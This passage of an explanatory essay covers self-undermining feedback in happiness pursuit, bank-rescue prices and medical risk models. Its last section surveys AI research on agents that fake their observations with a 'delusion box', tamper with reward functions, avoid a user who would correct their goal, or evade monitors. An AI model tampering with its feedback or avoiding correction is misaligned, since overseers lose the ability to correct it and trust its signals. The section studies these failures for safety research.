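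The third part is monitoring, in which the person compares how they feel with how they want to feel. Pursuing any goal requires this kind of comparison. But the person may also react emotionally to the result, for example with disappointment at not being happier. Zerwas and Ford call this reaction a meta-emotion. It is optional, and it changes how the person feels, which is what they are monitoring.

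Zerwas and Ford present their model as a diagram, but a simple equation makes its consequences clearer. Let m be how happy someone would be without the loop, g the level they want and h the level they reach. Suppose regulation raises happiness by K times the gap between g and h, while disappointment lowers it by c times the same gap:

h = m + K(g − h) − c(g − h)

Solving for the gap gives

g − h = (g − m)/(1 + K − c)

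Without disappointment, this is an ordinary controller whose error shrinks as its gain K increases. Disappointment reduces the effective gain. If c is greater than K, the loop makes the gap larger than if the person had done nothing. The equation applies only while c is less than 1 + K, because beyond that the gap would keep growing instead of settling.

Suppose someone would score 6 out of 10 without the loop, and that K is 0.5. The table gives the happiness they reach with two different goals:

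| Disappointment, c | Happiness with a goal of 8 | Happiness with a goal of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| 0.2 | 6.46 | 6.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.8 | 5.14 | 4.71 |

Wanting more happiness helps people whose regulation is stronger than their disappointment and harms people whose disappointment is stronger. In a mixed population, these effects could roughly cancel out. But stronger disappointment lowers happiness whatever the goal is. The equation also fits the result that valuing happiness did no harm in bad circumstances, because people who blame their circumstances have a low c.

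### Aspiration and concern

*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern in surveys of 1,815 people across five samples. It separated two traits that earlier research had combined. Aspiring to happiness means treating it as a very important goal. Concern about happiness means judging oneself for not being happy enough, as in "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me".

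Concern had an average correlation of −0.44 with overall well-being in the three samples with measures of well-being, and the correlation was −0.45 in the two samples followed up six months later. For aspiration, the correlations were only −0.05 and −0.10. Among people with the same level of concern, those who aspired more to happiness tended to have slightly higher well-being. The earlier findings linking valuing happiness to unhappiness therefore seem to come mainly from concern.

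In one sample, 159 women kept a diary for eight days and described their reactions to each day's best event. Women who were more concerned about happiness had more negative feelings about their own reactions, such as disappointment at how they had felt. Those who had more of these feelings had lower well-being six months later. In another sample, concern about happiness correlated with well-being at −0.28, but this shrank to −0.08 after the researchers accounted for such feelings.

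This supports the model but doesn't prove that concern causes unhappiness. Zerwas and colleagues measured well-being six months later without testing whether it had changed, so people who were unhappy from the start could produce the same correlation. Some of the statements that measure concern come close to measuring distress, such as "I get somewhat distressed if I don't feel happy". Most associations remained after the researchers accounted for a general tendency to worry, but four of 20 were no longer significant. An experiment that changed people's concern without changing their aspiration would be a stronger test.

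If the model is right, monitoring harms achievement mainly when people judge what they find. The comparison may do little damage by itself, although the Stravinsky experiment suggests that constant rating can reduce enjoyment. Pursuit can also harm monitoring, because wanting to be happy may lead people to analyse their feelings and so misread them. No single experiment has followed this whole chain.

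### Replications and cultural limits

Later studies have only partly reproduced the harm from valuing happiness. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* found that valuing happiness was related to only one of three aspects of well-being in a sample of Spanish women, who had more negative feelings if they valued happiness more. But in another experiment that Zerwas and Ford describe, people who had been led to value happiness felt lonelier after a film about intimacy. A hormonal marker also indicated more loneliness, so this evidence doesn't rely entirely on self-reports.

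Some ways of pursuing happiness seem to avoid the problem. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a replication study, favours prioritising positivity over valuing happiness. Prioritising positivity means arranging one's days to include activities one is likely to enjoy. In the feedback model, this improves regulation without requiring people to judge how they feel at each moment.

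The harm may also depend on culture. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research by Brett Ford and colleagues in which students who valued happiness more had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in East Asia. Ford's team suggested that people in Japan and Taiwan tend to think of happiness as shared with others, so those who value it spend more time with friends and family or helping people, which makes them happier. In *How to be happy from east to west*, Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that pursuing happiness goes better when people do it socially, flexibly and with achievable aims.

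Both proposals suggest that what people do in pursuit of happiness matters more than how much they want it. But most of the research above comes from Western countries, and *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* warns against generalising from them. It finds that many societies don't rank happiness among their highest values and that people don't everywhere want as much of it as possible. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

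The standard people judge themselves by can also come from those around them. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries. Those who felt more pressure to be happy and not sad generally had lower well-being, and the association was stronger in happier countries. This may be because people there compare themselves with cheerful neighbours and find it harder to blame their circumstances. But the survey measured everything at one time, so unhappiness may also make people notice the pressure more, especially where most others seem happy.

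## Prices and predictions that lose information when acted on

Acting on a share price or a medical forecast can make it less informative. Merely reading it has no effect, whereas people may change their feelings just by checking them. If traders expect a regulator to rescue any bank whose share price is low, the share prices of weak banks stop being low, and the regulator can no longer use them to identify those banks. If a doctor heeds a warning and prevents a heart attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

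### One price for two banks

Share prices are useful to regulators because traders often know things about a bank that regulators don't. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses what happens when someone uses a price to decide whether to step in. The price includes the value of any help traders expect the bank to receive.

Suppose a bank's shares are worth θ without help and a rescue adds 20. Rescues are costly, so the regulator wants to rescue only banks with θ below 50. Traders know θ, but the regulator doesn't. If the regulator somehow rescued exactly the right banks, prices would look like this:

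| Value without help, θ | Rescue? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 40 |
| 40 | Yes | 60 |
| 60 | No | 60 |
| 80 | No | 80 |

A price of 60 can mean either a sound bank or a weak one that is about to get help. Every price between 50 and 70 is ambiguous in the same way.

A regulator that sees only the price can't solve this with a simple rule. Suppose it rescues every bank whose price is below 50, and one bank is worth 40 without a rescue and 60 with one. Traders will be wrong about that bank whatever they expect. If they expect a rescue, the price is 60 and the regulator doesn't step in. If they don't, the price is 40 and it does.

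Bond and colleagues give a general argument that if a regulator has no information except bank prices, no set of prices is consistent with what the regulator then does. If two banks in different conditions had the same price, the regulator would treat them alike, so they would be worth different amounts and their prices would differ. But if every bank had a different price, the regulator could work out each bank's condition and rescue exactly the weak ones, which would make some prices the same. Bond and colleagues suggest that dealers in a real market might stop quoting prices because they would lose money by doing so.

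The ambiguity arises only if the intervention helps shareholders. If the regulator instead sells a weak bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, the bank's shares lose value. Weak banks' share prices then fall even further below those of sound banks, so the regulator can tell each bank's condition from its share price.

Bond and colleagues cite some evidence that expected help distorts prices. In one study, the price of weaker banks' debt rose after examiners gave the banks an unexpectedly poor rating. Two others found only a weak link between the price of a bank's debt and the bank's risk when government support was more likely. Investors may have priced the debt correctly in all three studies, since they cared about being repaid, but this made the price a poor guide to the bank's condition.

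### Why the regulator needs its own information

Suppose the regulator also inspects banks, and its estimate of θ can be wrong by up to κ in either direction. Two banks with the same price differ in θ by the value of a rescue, T, which is 20 here. The estimate always tells them apart if

κ < T/2

If the estimate can be off by up to 8, it will fall between 32 and 48 for the bank worth 40, and between 52 and 68 for the bank worth 60. An estimate of 48 is not enough to identify the bank's value, which could be anywhere from 40 to 56. A price of 60 is not enough either, but the two together show that the bank is worth 40. If the estimate could be off by up to 12, an estimate of 50 and a price of 60 would fit both banks, and again no consistent set of prices would exist.

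Inspections and prices are therefore complements, even though traders in this model know everything the regulator wants to know. A regulator that dismissed its inspectors because the market was well informed could no longer infer what traders know from prices.

Even when the regulator's own errors are slightly below the limit, it can still make mistakes in the full model, where shares gain value faster as a bank gets stronger. If traders expect it to rescue some banks just above the threshold, those banks' share prices rise, and banks that differ by less than T end up with the same price. The regulator can't always tell them apart, so it rescues some of the sounder ones, as traders expected. If it uses the price of debt, whose value levels off as a bank gets stronger, the mistake is rescuing too few banks. A regulator that watches both share and debt prices avoids both mistakes, provided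 its own errors are below T/2.

A prediction market would remove that limit. Traders would buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the regulator rescues the bank and 0 otherwise. The regulator could then calculate θ as P − 20Q, where P is the share price and Q is the contract's price. A share price of 60 means θ is 40 if the contract costs 1, and 60 if it costs nothing. Traders also can't bring about an unnecessary rescue by expecting one. If they expected a rescue when θ was 60, the shares would cost 80 and the contract 1, so the regulator would still calculate θ as 60. The contract only works if outsiders can verify whether the regulator has intervened, which is easier for a change in interest rates than for quiet pressure on a bank's managers.

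### Traders who hold back

The first model assumes that prices contain everything traders know. But traders put their information into a price only by trading on it, and the prospect of intervention can make trading on it less attractive. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) studies this second channel, and the 2011 working version explains the mechanism in detail.

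In their model, many small traders dislike risk, and each has some information about a firm. A trader's position depends on the expected gain divided by the variance of the firm's final value. The government uses both the share price and its own private information to help weak firms at the expense of strong ones.

Suppose the government's response to its own information offsets a tenth of any difference in firms' underlying strength. A trader's information is then 10% less useful for predicting the final value of the shares, but the variance in that value due to the firm's strength falls by 19%, because 0.9² = 0.81. The trader therefore takes a position about 11% larger on the same information (0.9/0.81 ≈ 1.11). Errors in the government's information add back some risk, so the true increase is a little smaller.

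A response to the price doesn't reduce traders' uncertainty, because they can see the price and already know what the response will be. The more the government relies on the price instead of its own information, the less traders bet on what they know, and the less information the price contains.

This result holds for mild corrections. In Bond and Goldstein's simulations, it held at least for corrections that offset up to 30% of the differences in firms' estimated strength. The result reverses if the government widens the differences between firms, for example by closing weak banks. Traders then face more risk when the government acts on its own information, so relying on the price makes it more informative.

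The two channels also lead to opposite advice about publishing information. In the first model, publishing the regulator's estimate before trading begins prevents the mistaken rescues. In the second, publishing the government's information about a firm makes the price less informative if corrections are mild, because traders no longer benefit from a response that reduces their risk. Announcing which firms the government wants to help makes the price more informative, because it removes uncertainty without revealing anything about the firms' strength. A regulator therefore needs to know which problem is worse in its market before deciding what to publish.

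A large trader may also want to mislead the government. *Trading for Bailouts* (Ahnert, Machado and Pereira, 2020) considers an informed investor who already owns a large block of a firm's shares. If the firm is sound, the investor could profit by buying more, but this would reveal the good news and make a bailout less likely. If the block is large enough, the investor does better by not buying, or even by selling. The government then learns less from the market, so it more often bails out firms that don't need it and fails to bail out firms that do.

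### Committing to rely less on the price

A government that has just seen an informative price wants to make full use of it. But traders anticipate this, so the government may do better by committing in advance to use the price less.

In Bond and Goldstein's model, if the government starts with the best possible weights on its own information and the price, shifting slightly towards its own information does almost no harm. But the shift makes traders trade more aggressively, which improves the price noticeably, so the government benefits overall. Ignoring the price completely would go too far, because the government would then gain nothing from the price being more informative.

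Such a promise is hard to enforce because nobody else can see the government's private information. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing a policymaker who is overconfident about their own information and so gives the price too little weight without promising anything.

In *Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback*, Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) reach a similar conclusion for traders with bad news. If a large sale would trigger a rescue, an investor who knows a firm is failing has less to gain from selling, because the rescue weakens the link between the firm's condition and the value of its shares. Everyone can be better off if the authority commits to intervene less often when market activity gives the strongest evidence for intervention, and more often when it gives evidence against it. Ahnert and colleagues instead propose that the government commit to some minimum support before trading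 begins. The investor then has less to gain from hiding good news, and the government can learn more before deciding whether to give additional support.

Commitment also helps in the first model, but it has a larger drawback there. Suppose the regulator sees only the share price P and commits to rescue a bank with probability (50 − P)/20 when P is between 30 and 50. It always rescues below that range and never above it. A bank worth 40 then has a price of 45, because a one-in-four chance of gaining 20 is worth 5. A bank worth 30 has a price of 40. Every price now reveals one value of θ, and trading can continue.

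But the regulator can't make full use of what it learns. It knows that the bank with a price of 45 is worth 40, and it would like to rescue that bank for certain. Yet the price is informative only because the regulator usually won't rescue the bank. Bond and colleagues prove that any rule based on the price of a single security departs from the regulator's preferred decisions over a range of θ at least as wide as T. In this example, the range runs from 10 to 50.

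### Steering by other people's forecasts

Central banks face the same problem if they let private forecasts guide them. Suppose a shock will push inflation from 2 to 4 per cent unless the central bank acts. The bank's target is 2 per cent, and it acts only when forecasters expect inflation to miss that target. If forecasters predict 2 per cent because they expect the bank to succeed, the bank does nothing and inflation rises to 4 per cent. If they predict 4 per cent, the bank acts and proves them wrong.

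Using a fuller model, Bernanke and Woodford found in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people form expectations rationally. Policies close to strict targeting are also likely to work badly. Looser rules based on forecasts tend to allow many equilibria, and nothing in the economy determines which one people will expect. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. Bond and colleagues' regulator needs its own inspections for a similar reason.

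Central bankers have also worried about markets' expectations of policy. Bernanke (2004), in *What policymakers can learn from asset prices*, warned that trying to meet those expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors", but saw them as a useful check on whether the Federal Reserve was communicating clearly. Loretta Mester, in the Cleveland Fed's *Remarks for the Session* (2020), discussed the opposite danger, that policymakers might persuade traders to accept their view of the economy. Asset prices would then reflect that view instead of what traders know independently, and agreement between the bank and the market would be weak evidence that either is right.

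### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A share price changes before anyone intervenes because traders anticipate the intervention. A medical prediction model usually estimates what will happen under the care patients received when researchers collected the data. If doctors change that care in response to the model, its prediction can be wrong even if it correctly estimated what would have happened under the old care.

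Suppose a model sorts 1,000 surgical patients into two groups. It gives 200 of them a 50% risk of a serious complication and the other 800 a 5% risk, and both figures are correct for patients who get no preventive treatment. Doctors then treat the 200, which cuts their risk to 10%:

| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Complications among the 800 | 40 | 40 |
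| Total complications | 140 | 60 |
| Share of warnings followed by a complication | 50% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients. It is the probability that a random patient with a complication had a higher score than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model has helped prevent 80 complications, yet it now seems to overestimate risk fivefold and be little better than guessing. If the treatment had cut the treated patients' risk to 5%, the same as everyone else's, the AUC would be exactly 0.5.

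*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) concludes that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that judged a model only by its accuracy might therefore withdraw one that was working.

### Accurate models that do harm

Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who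 benefit most.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment but only 20% without it. Under the new policy, the number of survivors falls from 500 to 400. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse.

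To interpret a change in AUC, you need to know whom doctors treated before and whom the model led them to treat. If doctors treated nobody before and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a sign of benefit, as with the surgical patients. It is a sign of harm if they treated everyone before and now treat only high-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove such rules for a simple setting with two groups of patients and an old policy that treated everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the AUC may also fall because the patients have changed.

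Another common test is calibration, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same people as before, or the change in treatment has no effect. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, should therefore lose its calibration, but the direction of the error differs. Surgical patients had fewer complications than the useful model predicted, while fewer cancer patients survived than the harmful model predicted. This comparison can still mislead if other aspects of care changed at the same time.

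Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatment and outcomes as well as accuracy. They argue that the best test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model, then compares outcomes for all of their patients with outcomes for all patients of the doctors without access.

### Retraining and performative prediction

Hospitals have to update their models because patients and care change. The obvious method is to fit a new model to recent data, but these data include the effects of the old model. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues compare this to a flu vaccination campaign. After widespread vaccination, the risk of flu looks low, and someone who overlooked the reason might conclude that vaccination was unnecessary.

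In the surgical example, a retrained model would give the 200 high-risk patients a score of 10%. If doctors treat only patients who score above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and its complications will rise from 20 back to 100. The next model will score the group at 50% again, and doctors will resume treatment. Total complications will alternate between 60 and 140, even though each model's scores match the data it was trained on.

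In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction: the prediction affects the outcome it is meant to predict. Write D(s) for the outcomes that occur when doctors use score s, and L(s′, D(s)) for the average error of another score s′ on those same outcomes. A score is performatively stable if

L(s, D(s)) ≤ L(s′, D(s)) for every s′

In other words, retraining the score after doctors start using it would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. Roughly, outcomes must not respond too strongly to changes in the prediction.

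Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) show why a stable score may be undesirable in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. In their example, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and the amount of treatment is proportional to the score. The score might then settle at 30%, where the patient gets half the full treatment and has a true risk of 30%.

Suppose doctors treat the 200 surgical patients in proportion to the score, half of them when it is 30% and all of them when it is 60%. Starting from 50%, successive retrained scores are about 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and they eventually settle at 30%. They settle because a one-point rise in the score lowers the true risk by only two-thirds of a point. Liley and colleagues show that the swings may never die out if it lowers the risk by a point or more.

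The table compares the stable score with two others, measuring error as the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a complication, 0 for none):

| Score | Share treated | True risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 36% | 60% | 26% | 0.202 |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 0.340 |

The stable score is perfectly calibrated, and no other score would better fit the outcomes that the stable score produces. But a score of about 36% has a smaller error on the outcomes it produces. Researchers call a score with the smallest such error performatively optimal. Patients would have the fewest complications with the least accurate score in the table, because it leads doctors to treat everyone.

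Nobody should deliberately inflate risk scores on this basis, since doctors would soon learn to discount them. A better approach would be for the model to estimate the risk without treatment, 50%, and for doctors to decide separately whether that risk warrants treatment. But once doctors treat most high-risk patients, the hospital has little data on what would happen to them without treatment.

### Holdout groups

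Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose getting this data from a holdout group, a random part of the population for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors give these patients the care they would have given without the model, and the next model is trained only on their data. Using patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Researchers could instead adjust for treatment in the analysis, but hospitals may not record everything doctors do in response to a score.

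Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. If a hospital refitted the score using data from women who had taken aspirin because of the original score, the new score could seriously underestimate their risk. Women in the holdout group would have no score calculated at their first scan, but could still get aspirin if ordinary good practice called for it.

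The holdout group has to be large enough to train a good model but no larger than necessary, because its members go without the model's benefits. In the surgical example, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would include about 20 at high risk. About 10 of them would have complications, about 8 more than if the model were used. The estimate of the high-risk patients' risk would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Holding out 400 patients would halve the standard error but lead to about 32 extra complications.

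A rough calculation shows how the best size depends on the population. Suppose N people pass through the system over some period. The hospital updates the model after each fraction δ of the period, and holds out n people each time. In arbitrary units, the total cost is

n/δ + N/n + Nδ

The first term is the loss to the people held out, the second comes from training each model on limited data, and the third comes from models going out of date between updates. For a million people, the total is smallest with 100 updates and 100 people held out each time, or 1% of the population overall. Each term is then 10,000. For 1,000 people, it is best to hold out 10%.

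The smallest total is 3N^(2/3). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a holdout strategy can achieve this growth rate under simplifying assumptions. If the hospital never updates the model, or keeps retraining it on patients who have already received scores, the total grows in proportion to N, because a lasting error in the model affects everyone who depends on it.

On this basis, they argue that not using a holdout group is often unethical, even though using one may seem ethically doubtful. A holdout group confines the harm to a few people chosen at random, whereas a biased model can harm the whole population. The argument is good for a large health system where risks are changing. It is much weaker for a small hospital, which would have to hold out a larger share of its patients, or for a model that is still accurate. The people held out also bear the harm mainly for the benefit of later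 patients, and reducing the total harm doesn't by itself make that fair to them.

A holdout group can also show whether the model is helping, which accuracy can't. In the surgical example, 14% of the patients held out would have complications, compared with 6% of the others. This comparison would understate the benefit if doctors learned from the scores how to recognise high-risk patients in the holdout group too. A trial that randomises doctors instead of patients largely avoids this, because doctors in the comparison group never see the scores.

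## Agents that can alter or discount their own evidence

Share prices lose information because traders react to what a regulator may do. An agent can also spoil its evidence on its own if its actions affect its sensors, as the worker did by holding a thermometer under the cold tap. Researchers in artificial intelligence have asked which goals would lead a perfectly rational agent to do the same. Some neuroscientists think that people have to discount their own evidence briefly whenever they move.

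### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box. The world produces an observation w, and the agent receives

o = d(w)

An agent may receive its observations through a program that at first passes them on unchanged, but that the agent can replace with one that produces any observation it likes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a similar function for rewards. In an extreme case, the agent observes the same reward whatever the true one was, so the mutual information between the true and observed rewards is zero.

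Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward between 0 and 1 that comes with each observation | Yes, to produce a constant reward of 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
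| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement learner gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Programming the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may do so at a lower P. If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

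The goal seeker needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the box could fake success in three steps and real success would take ten, a probability above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128, would be enough.

The knowledge seeker prefers the histories that it considered least likely at the start, because these rule out the most hypotheses. The agent wrote the box's program, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the box's output. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this argument assumes the box can't produce random observations. If the box could, the agent could fill its history with the results of coin tosses. That history would be very improbable, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

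The reinforcement learner only has to falsify its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they lose accurate information about the world. This difference matters if something in the world can damage the agent. When Ring and Orseau allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code, they found that the reinforcement learner could behave exactly like an agent that only tries to survive. It would fake its reward but still need accurate information about threats. The prediction seeker would face a dilemma, because watching for threats would expose it to observations it couldn't predict.

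These arguments are informal and concern idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Still, the arguments show that an agent that values the feedback itself can destroy that feedback without making any mistake.

### Utility over observations and over world states

The goal seeker's utility depends only on its observations:

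u = g(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that an agent built to maximise rewards would not share human goals. It proposes instead an agent that applies its own utility function to the predicted outcome of each plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the advantage with a button that people press to reward an agent. An agent that values button presses has a reason to seize the button. If the agent instead judges plans by what the people pressing the button would reward, a plan to seize it scores badly.

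An agent's own utility function protects it from the delusion box only if the function depends on something the box can't fake. The goal seeker has its own utility function, but faked observations satisfy it perfectly.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore calculates utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history h, which includes both its actions and its observations, to infer a model q of the world. Its utility is then

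u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the world's hidden states and the sum covers all such histories. In other words, the agent averages over everything that might really have happened, weighted by how probable each possibility is given what it has done and seen.

Suppose a robot has to get a floor clean. It can clean the floor, which works 80% of the time, or tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. If it tapes up the photograph, there is a 10% chance the floor is clean anyway.

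| Action | Chance that the camera shows a clean floor | Chance that the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 0.1 |

A robot that values the image of a clean floor covers the camera to produce that image, while one that values the state of the floor cleans the floor. If the second robot covered the camera, it would also see a clean floor, but it would know what it had done, and its model would predict the same image whether or not the floor was clean. Hibbard's utility has to take account of actions because a robot that considered only its images couldn't discount the false ones.

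Hibbard also analyses an agent that has to match a hidden variable in a small artificial world, and shows that it would not falsify its observations because it needs them to choose well. A simpler version uses a switch that flips with a probability of 1% at each step, and an agent that scores a point whenever it names the switch's position correctly. If it looks every time, it is always right. If it stops looking, then after n steps it is right with probability

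(1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2

which is about 91% after 10 steps and 57% after 100. Blocking its view would therefore cost it points. But Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations. Such an agent would have no reason to keep its sensors working, and if the world later changed, it might not find out.

### Reward tampering

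In practice, a reinforcement learner's reward comes from a physical process that it may be able to influence. Sensors report on the world, and a program called the reward function turns their reports into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent would have a reason to interfere with this process. Each arrow in a diagram means that one quantity can directly affect another. An agent can gain reward by influencing a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that quantity, to its reward.

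Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world that follows and R₂ the reward. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by improving the world:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

Now let F₂ be the reward function in use at the second step, O₂ the observation it receives, and V₂ the way the sensors turn the state into that observation. If the agent can affect F₂ or V₂, there are two more paths:

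A₁ → F₂ → R₂

A₁ → V₂ → O₂ → R₂

An agent that rewrites its reward function uses the path through F₂, and one that uses a delusion box takes the path through V₂. An agent can have an incentive to do either only if the corresponding path exists. The path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow shows only that one quantity can affect another.

A designer can remove the path from F₂ to the reward by making the agent judge all future states by its present reward function. Instead of maximising the sum of R(Sₜ; Fₜ), the agent at step 1 maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; F₁). It then can't raise its score just by changing the function. But another path may remain:

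A₁ → F₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

An agent's future reward function will guide its future actions, and those actions will affect states that its current reward function evaluates. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its reward function unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. It is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

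| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and foresees that a changed function would change its actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if that function would guide all its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds once corrected |
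| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user resembles a person who avoids dogs, since both stay away from the encounter that would correct them. The person has a false belief about dogs, but the agent may understand its situation perfectly and have the wrong goal. Protecting a goal is useful when the goal is right. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to rewrite one's own goals is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function lets the user correct it, but it also doesn't protect that function from accidents.

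Treating corrections as evidence avoids this choice but creates other problems. The agent has an incentive to make the evidence as informative as possible, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Its designer also has to specify in advance what each correction implies about the user's wishes, including corrections that the agent has influenced.

To deal with false observations, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This can also create a new incentive, because the reward then depends on how the agent's model stores those beliefs. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1). A retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which an unchanged reward function would treat as 90% confidence that the floor is dirty. An agent that foresaw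 this might keep its old model even if the new one were more accurate. The designer can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its model would never change, but the reward function still has to interpret the beliefs correctly.

An agent that shares a sensor with its reward function has some reason to leave the sensor alone, because it needs the information to act. If the reward function has a separate sensor, the agent can falsify that sensor's readings and still get accurate information from its own. A second sensor outside the loop makes a thermostat's errors easier to detect, but an agent that can falsify the second sensor's readings, and gains from doing so, can make it useless as a check. Even without deliberate tampering, training a system against a monitor can favour behaviour that the monitor does not detect, which makes the monitor's readings less informative.

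### Learning about the world through the same sensors

An agent that values states of the world has no direct motive to fake its observations, but it still has to learn about the world through sensors it can alter. *Embedded Agency* describes the general problem. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for observations and actions, but a real agent and its sensors, memory and model are all part of the world it acts on.

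The robot in the example cleans the floor because it knows that covering the camera doesn't. But while the photograph is in place, the images are the same whether covering the camera cleans the floor or merely hides it. If the robot gives a probability c to the idea that covering cleans the floor, it values covering at

c + 0.1(1 − c)

When c is above about 0.78, this exceeds the 0.8 the robot expects from cleaning. The robot would then cover its camera because of an honest mistake, and no later image would correct it. Its overestimate persists because covering the camera hides the results, whereas in the hot stove effect people correct their overestimates because they keep trying the option and see the results.

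*Embedded Agency* describes corrupt states as potentially "self-aggrandizing" when the feedback about a state comes from that state itself. One remedy is to get the feedback from another source. The robot could remove the photograph, or feel for dirt with its brushes. Hibbard's agent learns about its delusion box similarly. During training it overrides its sensors for a few steps, then stops and finds that the observations have usually advanced as far as they would have without the interruption. Something outside must therefore have kept running during the override. The agent has to do this kind of probing before it can tell which of its actions deceive it.

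Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted value tends to choose plans that its model overrates. If the model is wrong about the sensors, the outcome may not reveal the mistake.

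Specifying what the agent should value is also hard. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which works only if the agent can identify John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. An agent whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences could succeed by changing those preferences. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people want only the drug, and concludes that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked".

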